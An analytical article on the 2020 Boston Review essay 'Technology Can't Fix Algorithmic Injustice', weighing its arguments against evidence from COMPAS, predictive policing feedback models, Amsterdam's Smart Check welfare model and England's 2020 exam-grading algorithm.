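# "Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice": the political framing of AI fairness

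## The essay and the debate it entered

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores or sorts people or places, either to make decisions about them or to guide the people who do. Lenders use these systems to assess loan applicants, police departments to decide where to send patrols, and employers to screen job applications. Many of the systems use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones, rather than following rules written by a programmer.

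A well-known example came from American health care in 2019. Many health systems used a program that ranked patients so that the sickest could get extra help. It affected roughly a hundred million people. Its designers used the amount of money spent on a patient's care as a measure of sickness. But American society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Mullainathan (2019), one of the four researchers who found the error, wrote in a newspaper column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, that correcting it would more than double the number of Black patients who got the extra help. As far as the researchers could tell, the manufacturer did not intend the bias.

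This is a case of algorithmic injustice, which is unjust treatment or outcomes that an algorithmic decision system produces, repeats or worsens. It stems from structural injustice, the disadvantage that institutions and social patterns produce over time, and not only from one person's prejudice. By the end of 2019, few people in the field doubted that such cases existed. The disagreement was about what kind of problem these cases were, and therefore who should solve it.

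Early the next year, *Boston Review*, an American magazine of politics and ideas, published one answer, *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, by Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim. Princeton University's *News & Announcements* page dates the essay to January 9, 2020. All three were then at Princeton. Zimmermann, a political philosopher who now teaches at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, held a postdoctoral post shared by two Princeton centers. One of them, the Center for Information Technology Policy, lists Zimmermann's project as "The Algorithmic Is Political". Di Rosa was a doctoral student in philosophy, and Kim was a doctoral student in political theory.

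That October the essay won the 2020 David Roscoe Award for early-career essays on science, ethics and society, according to The Hastings Center's *Award-Winning Essay* notice. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, gives the award for writing that a general audience can follow. The genre matters when judging the argument, because a magazine essay compresses steps that a journal article would defend at length.

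### The argument in outline

"Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice" makes a weaker claim than its title, which sounds as if engineering were useless against such injustice. On The Hastings Center's reading, the thesis is that such injustice raises moral and political problems as well as technical ones. In extracts on the British politics blog A/UK, the authors likewise call choosing the concepts behind a predictive policing program "as much a moral enterprise as it is a technical one". This leaves engineers plenty to do, and it means that nobody can refute the thesis just by pointing to a successful repair. Engineers could correct the hospital program, for example, but only once somebody had made the moral decision that extra help should follow need and not past spending.

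Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers choose the concepts and variables that a system works with, such as "creditworthiness", and these choices are moral as well as technical.
2. The data come from an unjust society. A system with flawless decision rules would still learn from the results of past injustice, and its outputs can shape the data from which it later learns (a feedback loop).
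3. There may be some systems that nobody should deploy, however well engineers optimize them.
4. Decisions of this kind, including the decision whether to use a system at all, belong to all members of society and not to developers and companies alone.
5. Therefore algorithmic injustice is a moral and political problem as well as a technical one, and dealing with it takes democratic deliberation.

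Two of these steps need scrutiny. The claim about non-deployment is hedged ("there may be some"), so it asserts very little until someone names the systems and explains what is wrong with them. The move from "this is a moral choice" to "citizens should make it" needs its own argument, because societies leave many moral choices to doctors, judges and expert agencies. In the A/UK extracts, "Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice" draws a comparison with new drugs, which go through controlled trials before approval and which manufacturers may have to recall. The comparison is a good argument for checking a system before anyone uses it. But the people who check drugs are mostly specialists, so a reader could accept everything up to that point and conclude that algorithms need a regulator more than they need a public debate.

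### The view it opposed

Four weeks before the essay came out, Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided AI reformers into two camps. "Bias-fixers" believed that engineers could remove prejudice from the systems "with a bit more math". "Bias-blockers" believed that AI should not be used at all in some high-stakes decisions. The fixers, who included most of the large technology companies, still held the prevailing view. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI, stated it on Twitter: "Bias in data can be fixed."

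The best case for technical fixes came from the hospital study itself. Mullainathan compared it with an earlier experiment on hiring, in which he and the economist Marianne Bertrand had answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names drew 50 percent more calls for interview. The experiment took months of faxes and dummy voicemail boxes, and it did not show which firms were at fault. The researchers could audit the hospital program at their desks, by examining its output for hundreds of thousands of patients and mapping the racial differences. The program was also easier to correct. Both the researchers and the manufacturer soon had a corrected prototype, whereas training people out of unconscious bias has modest effects at best. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, writing with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, had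 already argued more generally that algorithms force people to be specific about trade-offs between values, and that with the right safeguards they could be "a positive force for equity".

Both texts treat bias as more than a technical bug. Mullainathan made his optimism conditional on "proper regulation", meaning stored training data and a well-funded agency of trained auditors, and he said the United States did not have it. He also granted that better algorithms "won't resolve the deep, structural bias" in the country. So he and Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim disagree less than their titles suggest. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what they compare the program with, and both sides could be right about the hospital. Mullainathan compares a biased program with a biased person and finds the program easier to inspect and correct. Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim want people also to compare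 the program with having no program, and to ask what happens to the injustice that produced the data.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a Princeton computer scientist who once considered the fairness movement his intellectual home, offers an explanation for the engineering view's strong appeal. Fairness let engineers set the social context aside and work on a clean mathematical problem. It gave lawyers new puzzles under established anti-discrimination law, and companies found it much less threatening than calls for systemic reform. Narayanan concludes that the movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm, partly because of its "depoliticized lens", which is close to what the Princeton essay "Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice" had argued five years earlier. He bases this conclusion on individual cases rather than a count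 of outcomes, and he credits the movement with some real corrections, such as British police changing a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods.

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum had questioned the focus on fixing biased AI before the essay appeared. In "The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence", published in December 2018, they objected that the goal is always to repair AI systems, "never to use a different system or no system at all". Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, answered them within the month in *False Dilemmas*. She compared them to people who watch houses burn and tell the firefighters to think about urban planning. She pointed out that biased systems were already in use, and that a person can work to make a tool less harmful while arguing that nobody should use it. Her reply is fair,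 but it doesn't undermine the essay's thesis, which is that fairness is not only a technical problem.

A year later Birhane and Cummins (2019), in *Algorithmic Injustices*, called for a rethinking that goes beyond technical solutions and starts from the groups that suffer most. Abeba Birhane told a leading AI conference that month, as Axios reported, that developers should ask of a tool, "is it even necessary in the first place?" About three weeks after the essay appeared, the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness held a session on refusal. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020), announcing it under the title *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, wrote that critical scholars now commonly asked whether a system should be built at all, but that many people trained in machine learning had barely encountered the question. They also asked who gets to decide whether a project goes forward,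 since the engineer usually does not. Others had thus already raised the idea of rejecting a system, and the essay mainly added a political theorist's answer to the question of who should decide.

### Does fear of strong AI distract from present harms?

The essay opens by criticizing public debate about AI for dwelling on "strong" or general AI, meaning systems that could perform general tasks and operate without human control, and on the danger that such systems might end the human race. Zimmermann and colleagues call these "legitimate long-term worries", but argue that putting them "center stage" draws attention away from the ethical questions already raised by "weak" or "narrow" AI, which is built for one kind of task and is already changing courts, workplaces and welfare offices.

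Powles and Nissenbaum had made a similar complaint, but they saw the work on bias as the distraction. Although claims that one concern distracts from another are hard to check, the one about existential risk was still being made in 2023, when the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, recounts that existential risk from AI had by then reached the agenda in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

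Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between groups.

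Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If doomsday stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read the stories should rate those harms lower. The table gives the relevant estimates. The adjusted p-value accounts for the study's many hypotheses, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

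| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential-risk stories | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5 scale) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1–5 scale) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10 scale) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

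Only one of the seven estimates is in the direction the distraction claim predicts. At nearly half a point on a ten-point scale, it is not trivial, but it narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and no effect appeared when the measurement was repeated in the larger Study 3. The only clear effect is in the opposite direction. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms. The stories also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever stories they had read.

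This is decent evidence that a handful of alarming headlines does not push present harms out of people's minds, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Everyone in the sample, including the control group, had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT before the first study began, so the experiment measures only the effect of five more items. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money to divide among risks. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes's own cautious conclusion that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

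The essay complained about what is at the center of public debate, which is at least partly a matter of agendas. The evidence on agendas is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, accepts that the Zurich result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts that result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. Talk of doomsday did reach Downing Street, so it won a place on the agenda, but showing that it displaced something else would require comparing what governments and funders did with what they would otherwise have done.

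Extinction seems to compete poorly with other AI risks for the general public's concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk did worst of all themes in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children did best. The essay's opening is therefore probably wrong about ordinary people's concern, though whether it is right about institutions remains open. None of the numbered steps in the main argument above depends on this claim, because developers would still be choosing what "high-risk" means even if newspapers had never covered extinction.

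The split between weak and strong AI has aged worse. It made sense in January 2020, when a bail tool and a hypothetical thinking machine had almost nothing in common. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, and Zimmermann noted on a Princeton blog that parts of the technology community both hoped and feared it might be a step closer to something more. Today one general-purpose model can write software, hold a conversation, rank job applicants and work through long tasks with little supervision. By the essay's definitions, it is hard to say whether such a model is weak or strong AI. Generality no longer separates present problems from future ones, and the same safety test or law may now apply to both. The distinction by use still holds. A system that ranks applicants makes the same kind of decision whether its developers built it for that task alone or for many, and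 it raises the same questions about its concepts and data.

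## Why better data and fairness metrics do not settle the question

Engineers can try to repair an unjust system by giving it better data or by adjusting it until it satisfies a fairness metric, a statistical condition such as equal error rates across groups. The essay uses predictive policing as its main example of data carrying past injustice into a well-made system. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next.

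### The policing loop

In the example from the extracts on A/UK, police have watched Black, Indigenous and Latinx neighborhoods more closely than others. Officers find more crime where they look harder, so the records overstate those neighborhoods' share of crime. Software trained on the records flags the same neighborhoods, the department sends officers there, and the software then learns from the new records those officers produce. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that injustice is "not only replicated, but in fact further entrenched".

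Predictive policing can create a feedback loop that either replicates the bias in past crime records or entrenches it, depending partly on how a police department turns forecasts into patrols. Suppose a city's north and south districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south because police spent more time in the north. Suppose also that the next 100 records are split between the districts in the same proportion as the patrols. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the old records, the totals become 120 and 80, and the north's share stays at 60 percent. If it sends every patrol to the north because more crime was recorded there, the totals become 160 and 40, and the north's share rises to 80 percent.

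In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled the problem as an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, with a different color for each district. The color of a ball drawn each day determines where the officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in. When both districts have equal crime, the long-run estimate is random, with odds that depend only on the starting balls. In the invented city, the north's estimated share of crime averages 60 percent and typically lands within about five points of that, so the software has almost no chance of learning that the districts have equal crime.

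If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. This gives the essay only limited support, because the model favors the district that really has slightly more crime, regardless of which one the police favored at the start. But correcting the police's initial preference can take a very long time. If the south of the invented city had a tenth more crime than the north, the city would need roughly 7,000 records before the south's total caught up.

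Residents also report crimes, and their calls do not depend on where the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. In the 10-and-11 case, the quieter district should get 48 percent of the patrols. Their formula gives it 46 percent if reports carry half the weight in the data, and 38 percent if they carry a tenth. The danger is therefore greatest for offenses that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. An earlier simulation of drug policing by Lum and Isaac fed Oakland's police records to PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. Its predictions moved away from the pattern of drug use implied by public health data and kept sending officers back to the same neighborhoods. These results were simulated and do not describe what Oakland police had done.

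The loop also has a technical remedy. Ensign and colleagues showed that changing the data that go into the software, without changing the software itself, lets their model learn the true crime rates. The invented city illustrates the general idea, since dividing each district's new records by the number of patrols sent there gives the same result for both districts. The loop is therefore partly an engineering problem, which makes it a weaker argument against technical fixes than the essay suggests.

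However, the remedy assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. That assumption fails if officers make arrests in one district for things that earn a warning in another, and counting patrols will not reveal the difference. The remedy also needs a goal. Ensign and colleagues chose to allocate police in proportion to each district's share of crime. A city might prefer to give violent crime more weight, or to send fewer officers where residents have had too many, and better data cannot settle which goal to choose.

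### Choosing what to predict

The essay points out that developers also have to decide what concepts such as "creditworthiness" and "high-risk individual" mean. A lender could define creditworthy applicants as those unlikely to miss a payment, or as those likely to be profitable, which might include people who often pay late and run up fees. The lender would approve different applicants under each definition, even with the same data and method.

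Some courts use tools that label defendants "high risk." The label suggests that a person is likely to commit another crime, but the tools are usually built and tested on data about new arrests. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) points out the large gap between reoffending and rearrest, citing FBI figures in which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Many people who reoffend are therefore recorded as not having done so, and if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, even a test of the tool's fairness may mislead. More arrest records would make estimates of rearrest more precise but would still omit crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

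Every measurement involves choices, but the essay's claim that these choices are moral is convincing when a different definition would shift a serious harm from some people to others. This is clearly the case for decisions about jail, credit and medical care, and much less so for a program that sorts photographs.

### When fairness metrics conflict

A developer might reply that definitions matter less if somebody tests the results for fairness. The best-known such test was of COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who went two years without a new arrest, ProPublica found that COMPAS had labeled Black defendants "high risk" 1.9 times as often as white ones (Green, 2021, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). The program's maker,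 Northpointe, answered that this was the wrong test. A "high risk" label meant about the same probability of reoffending for Black and white defendants, so Northpointe considered the tool fair.

Both were right about the numbers. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates: among people who do not have the predicted outcome, the share wrongly flagged as having it. Northpointe was comparing precision, the share of flagged people who do have the outcome. Chouldechova showed that the two measures are tied together:

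FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate and PPV is precision. FNR is the miss rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. In an invented example, a tool has 70 percent precision and a 30 percent miss rate in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
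|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (30% of all flags) | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 90 / 700 ≈ 13% |

The tool works equally well in both groups by two reasonable standards, yet a harmless person in Group A is more than twice as likely to get a false flag, solely because the base rates differ. In Chouldechova's Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With equal precision and equal miss rates, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Most of the remaining gap reflects the lower miss rate for Black defendants. Even after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offenses and severity of the charge, Chouldechova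 found that the odds of a false flag were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three fairness conditions. The first is that a given score means the same thing in every group. The other two are that the average score is the same across groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgment.

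Somebody therefore has to choose, and the choice depends on how a flag affects people. Defendants who would never reoffend have reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is their chance of being wrongly labeled. Judges have reason to care about precision, because if the same label meant different risks for different groups, they would have an incentive to treat people with the same label differently. Chouldechova showed that if flagged defendants receive a heavier penalty, then among people who do not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. In the table's example, if a flag meant 30 extra days in jail, members of Group A who would not reoffend would serve about five more days on average than their counterparts in Group B. Where a flag brings help instead, as in some supervision programs, a false positive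 may benefit the person flagged.

Adjusting the tool shifts the harm elsewhere. Chouldechova found that COMPAS would have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants in Broward County who went on to reoffend in order to equalize false positive rates while keeping precision equal. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, which a court could do by setting a different cutoff for each group. According to Green, American antidiscrimination law would generally forbid giving up equal precision this way.

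None of this proves that all metrics are equally good. A defender of COMPAS can hold that fairness requires equal precision, and that unequal false positive rates are a regrettable by-product of unequal base rates. On that view there is no dilemma. But it is a moral view about what courts owe defendants, and it needs a moral defense that the formula can't supply, which is all the essay's thesis requires.

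Green thinks reformers can escape the conflict by looking beyond the moment of decision. They could reduce the social disparities that lead to different base rates, and they could reduce the harm that follows from an unfavorable decision. Reducing disparities could work mathematically, because the conflict disappears when base rates are equal. Reducing harm would make errors less serious. A false "high risk" label would matter far less if it led to a reminder about a court date instead of jail. Both are good reasons to look beyond the algorithm, but they offer little help to a judge who has to use risk scores before such reforms are made.

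### Fairness as a property of institutions

A system could also pass these tests and still be unjust. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant regardless of the facts. A comparison between groups would show no disparity, even though the judge has ignored everyone's right to a proper hearing.

Narayanan similarly asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do rather than for what they had done. Defendants might still find the score hard to understand or challenge, and neighborhoods that already had many residents behind bars would still suffer the wider effects. Narayanan complains that fairness research has made racial disparity the main issue and given these other objections less attention, though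 he does not say that they succeed.

From this he argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is "effectively a category error". He thinks fairness belongs to the whole arrangement that makes a decision, including the organization, the officials who act on the scores, the people they judge and the society around them. His best evidence is Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. According to the research he quotes, the cause was how judges responded to the scores rather than a more biased tool. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which an audit of the software alone would have missed.

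Audits for bias can also fail to detect that a tool does not work. Narayanan describes a video program for assessing job applicants that gave the same person a much higher score when testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Even if such a program favored no race or sex, it should not be used to judge anyone.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) describes a technology giant that drives up rents in a growing city, where Mandy, a low-paid single mother, faces eviction. The company then helps run a lending program that satisfies a metric for equal opportunity, and Mandy gets the largest loan available. She will probably end up deep in debt, and rents remain as high as before. The example shows how a fair distribution of one good can leave structural injustice untouched, though it proves nothing about lending in general, because Kasirzadeh built it to make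 the loan a poor remedy.

"Category error" is still too strong if it means that people can learn nothing about fairness from metrics. Testing a car's brakes is useful even though its safety also depends on the driver and the road. Narayanan himself regards metrics as diagnostics that may reveal a problem in the larger system, and objects to treating them as conditions a system must satisfy. Besides the British police tool, his short list of corrections includes Facebook's changes to its ad targeting and Amazon's handling of a gender-biased résumé screener, which the company scrapped rather than fixed. Narayanan adds that none of these corrections would have happened without public scrutiny and legal action or the threat of it.

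### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Few governments have tried harder than Amsterdam's to build a fair system. The city began after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities, using a risk-profiling algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefits fraud. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* jointly investigated the project, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account.

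In 2019, the city began designing the model, called Smart Check, to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes.

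The city also had to pick a fairness metric. It chose the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in a group, so that each group would carry an equal burden of needless investigations. Figures for the original model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show how much this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
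|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, whose flags were more likely to be mistakes. To correct the bias it had chosen to measure, the city changed how much weight each past case carried in training. Afterward the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western nationals at almost the same rate. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else.

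In 2023 the city tried the corrected Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about another year to refine it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found such a biased result very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased.

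This case falls well short of proving that nobody can build a fair model. Some of the failure was ordinary engineering. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries, so a cutoff based on the training data flagged far too many people. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the cutoff, though the cutoff would not explain why the bias reversed. Chance might explain part of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged a fifth of applicants, a 22 percent gap between men and women in a pilot of this size would be at the edge of statistical significance. The published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model, which makes comparing the two less certain. There are also few similar cases for comparison. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits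 of Ethical AI* calls its investigation one of the first in-depth looks at a system built under such guidelines.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, offers broader support for the essay. She reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, concluded that they can measure how many more men than women a hiring program selects, but not whether the difference is justified. Weerts still thinks it should be possible to use algorithms for tasks such as fraud detection in some cases, "if you really do it right", but she doubts that doing it right is worth the expense.

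The most useful evidence from Amsterdam may come from before the pilot. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the project. Bias was one of its concerns, but the council also argued in its letter that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" and put fundamental rights at risk. The city ran its first bias test in May. Even a perfect result would not have answered the council's objection, because the council questioned whether the city should score its poorest residents at all.

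## The case for not building some systems

"Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice" allows for objections like the one from Amsterdam's Participation Council. Zimmermann and colleagues want society to ask, before anyone deploys a system, "Should we even use weak AI in this domain at all?" They write that for some systems the answer may be no, "no matter how much we can optimize them".

The phrase about optimizing sets a high bar, because it excludes any system whose only fault is one that engineers could repair. People who want to stop a system usually give one of three reasons:

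- It does not work, because it is inaccurate or biased.
- It works, but its purpose is bad or pointless.
- It works, but it helps an unjust institution run more smoothly.

Better engineering can answer only the complaint that a system does not work. Amsterdam's model failed its pilot, and a better model might have passed. In a 2021 Princeton Engineering podcast interview, *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused*, Zimmermann also describes Amazon's résumé screener as badly designed. The screener had learned from a workforce with few women, so it marked down applicants whose résumés mentioned, for example, captaining a women's soccer team. Zimmermann does not take this to show that learning from past data is always wrong.

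Some failures may be impossible to fix. More data will not help if nothing the system can measure is related to what the developer wants to predict. Even so, "it doesn't work" is a weak reason for refusing a system, since it stops applying if somebody gets the system to work. The essay's claim therefore depends on the other two reasons.

### Systems with a bad purpose

In 2021, Zimmermann took up the question of purpose in a second *Boston Review* essay, "Stop Building Bad AI". Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* summarizes the essay as a demand to think "not just about profit or performance, but above all about purpose". A later conversation about the essay, in *The algorithmic is political* (Zimmermann and Lord, 2024), identifies its target as the widespread assumption that deploying AI tools and gradually improving them will eventually benefit everyone.

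In the Princeton interview, Zimmermann applies this to programs that score users' beauty by measuring distances between facial features. According to Input's *AI algorithm scores are only worsening our obsession with beauty*, such tools examine details like puffy eyelids and the sharpness of the jawline, and recommend cosmetic remedies, including surgery. Zimmermann says one of them left dark-skinned faces out of its ranking of the most beautiful people altogether. Its developers could probably correct that with more varied photographs, but the program would still rate symmetrical faces as better. Zimmermann asks why anyone needs a machine to do this.

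That is a good question for an investor, but a weak reason for saying that nobody should deploy the program. People buy many pointless things, and Zimmermann grants that nobody has to get a beauty score. Zimmermann answers that tools that look harmless can become dangerous. The Chinese company Megvii, which developed the beauty-scoring tool Face++, also worked with Huawei to test a "Uighur alarm", which would use facial recognition to identify members of China's Uighur minority. But the wrong in that case is the alarm. Similar techniques unlock phones, and if possible misuse were enough to rule out a system, it would rule out nearly all facial recognition.

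The alarm itself is a much better example for the essay. If it worked badly, some Uighurs would escape notice, and every improvement in its accuracy would help the police find more of the people they are persecuting. Whether greater accuracy makes a system more harmful is a useful test of whether an objection is really about the system's purpose. The beauty program does not clearly meet this test, because a more accurate score is neither more harmful nor more useful than a less accurate one.

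Zimmermann also discusses a tool with which researchers at Stanford tried to predict from people's faces whether they were gay. Zimmermann objects to its "expressive harm", the harm an action does through the message it sends. Using the tool at all would lend support to the idea that people's faces reveal their character, which has a long history in racist pseudoscience. On this view the tool would be objectionable even if it guessed better than people do. But expressive harm is hard to weigh, and someone might reply that a careful explanation could counter the message. A simpler objection is that in a country that punishes homosexuality, a tool that identifies gay people becomes more dangerous as it becomes more accurate.

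### Efficient tools in unjust institutions

Unlike a Uighur alarm, most of the systems that worry Zimmermann have purposes that sound reasonable, such as helping courts and police do their work. In these cases, Zimmermann objects to the institution using the system, arguing that if policing is unjust, a tool that "just accelerates what we currently have" will increase the injustice.

Suppose police make most of their drug possession arrests in Black neighborhoods, although people elsewhere use drugs just as much. Software that halves the time needed to process an arrest, and never makes a mistake, would let them make twice as many arrests in the same places, and no audit of the software would find anything wrong with it.

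Architects have had a similar debate. In Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), Ethan Zuckerman describes a campaign that the architect Raphael Sperry began in 2003 against designing spaces for executions and prolonged solitary confinement. Sperry and his colleagues held that the quality of a prison's design is "of secondary importance" when the people inside should not be there. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing such spaces. The ban covered only these two practices, which the campaigners thought no prison should have, and left architects free to design the rest of the prison.

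Zimmermann's main example, facial recognition in policing, is less clear. Studies had shown that these systems made more mistakes with darker faces, and some companies responded that they needed more varied data. A Google subcontractor sought out Black and homeless people in American cities, offered them five-dollar gift cards, and told them they were playing a "selfie game" while it recorded their faces. Zimmermann concludes that trying to optimize the technology undermined justice by exploiting the people the faulty tools had already burdened.

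The deception was wrong, but Google could have asked for consent and paid people properly, so the episode does not show that improving facial recognition has to be unjust. Google also wanted the faces to improve face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone, not for policing, according to the *New York Daily News*, which broke the story in October 2019. The stronger argument is that police could use a system that recognized everyone equally well mainly to watch neighborhoods they already watched too closely, and equal accuracy would not make that surveillance fair.

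In the interview, Zimmermann calls for "temporary" non-deployment of such systems until policing and criminal justice become more equitable, and allows that automation might then be acceptable. Enough institutional change could therefore justify using the software, though technical improvements alone could not. This position is more plausible but less dramatic than a permanent ban.

*Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach 2022), a related article, explains why accuracy might not be enough. Fair procedures treat relevantly similar cases alike. In an unjust society, two defendants with identical criminal records may not be relevantly similar, because one may have a record only for things that police ignored in the other's neighborhood. Algorithms "left to their own devices" lack a good enough model of such differences, so people have to deliberate about them. This argument supports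 keeping people involved, but not necessarily rejecting the tool. It is also in tension with Zimmermann's warning in the interview about automation bias, people's tendency to stop questioning a decision once a computer has produced it. If that tendency is strong, adding a human reviewer may change little.

### England's exam algorithm

In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithmic decision system within days of its first use. The pandemic had forced the cancellation of school exams, including A-levels, which largely determine university admissions. In England, the exam regulator Ofqual asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank their students in every subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's model ignored the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school should receive, mostly from the school's recent results, and assigned them in rank order. A brilliant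 student at a school where no one had recently earned an A was therefore unlikely to get one.

Zimmermann says in the interview that the algorithm downgraded about 40 percent of grades, and that a student might go "from an A to a fail". Ofqual's figures support the percentage. The model put 39.1 percent of A-level grades in England below the teachers' predictions, which were generous overall. But the example of an A becoming a fail, a drop of five steps, is misleading about the usual change. The model lowered 35.6 percent of grades by one step, 3.3 percent by two and 0.2 percent by three.

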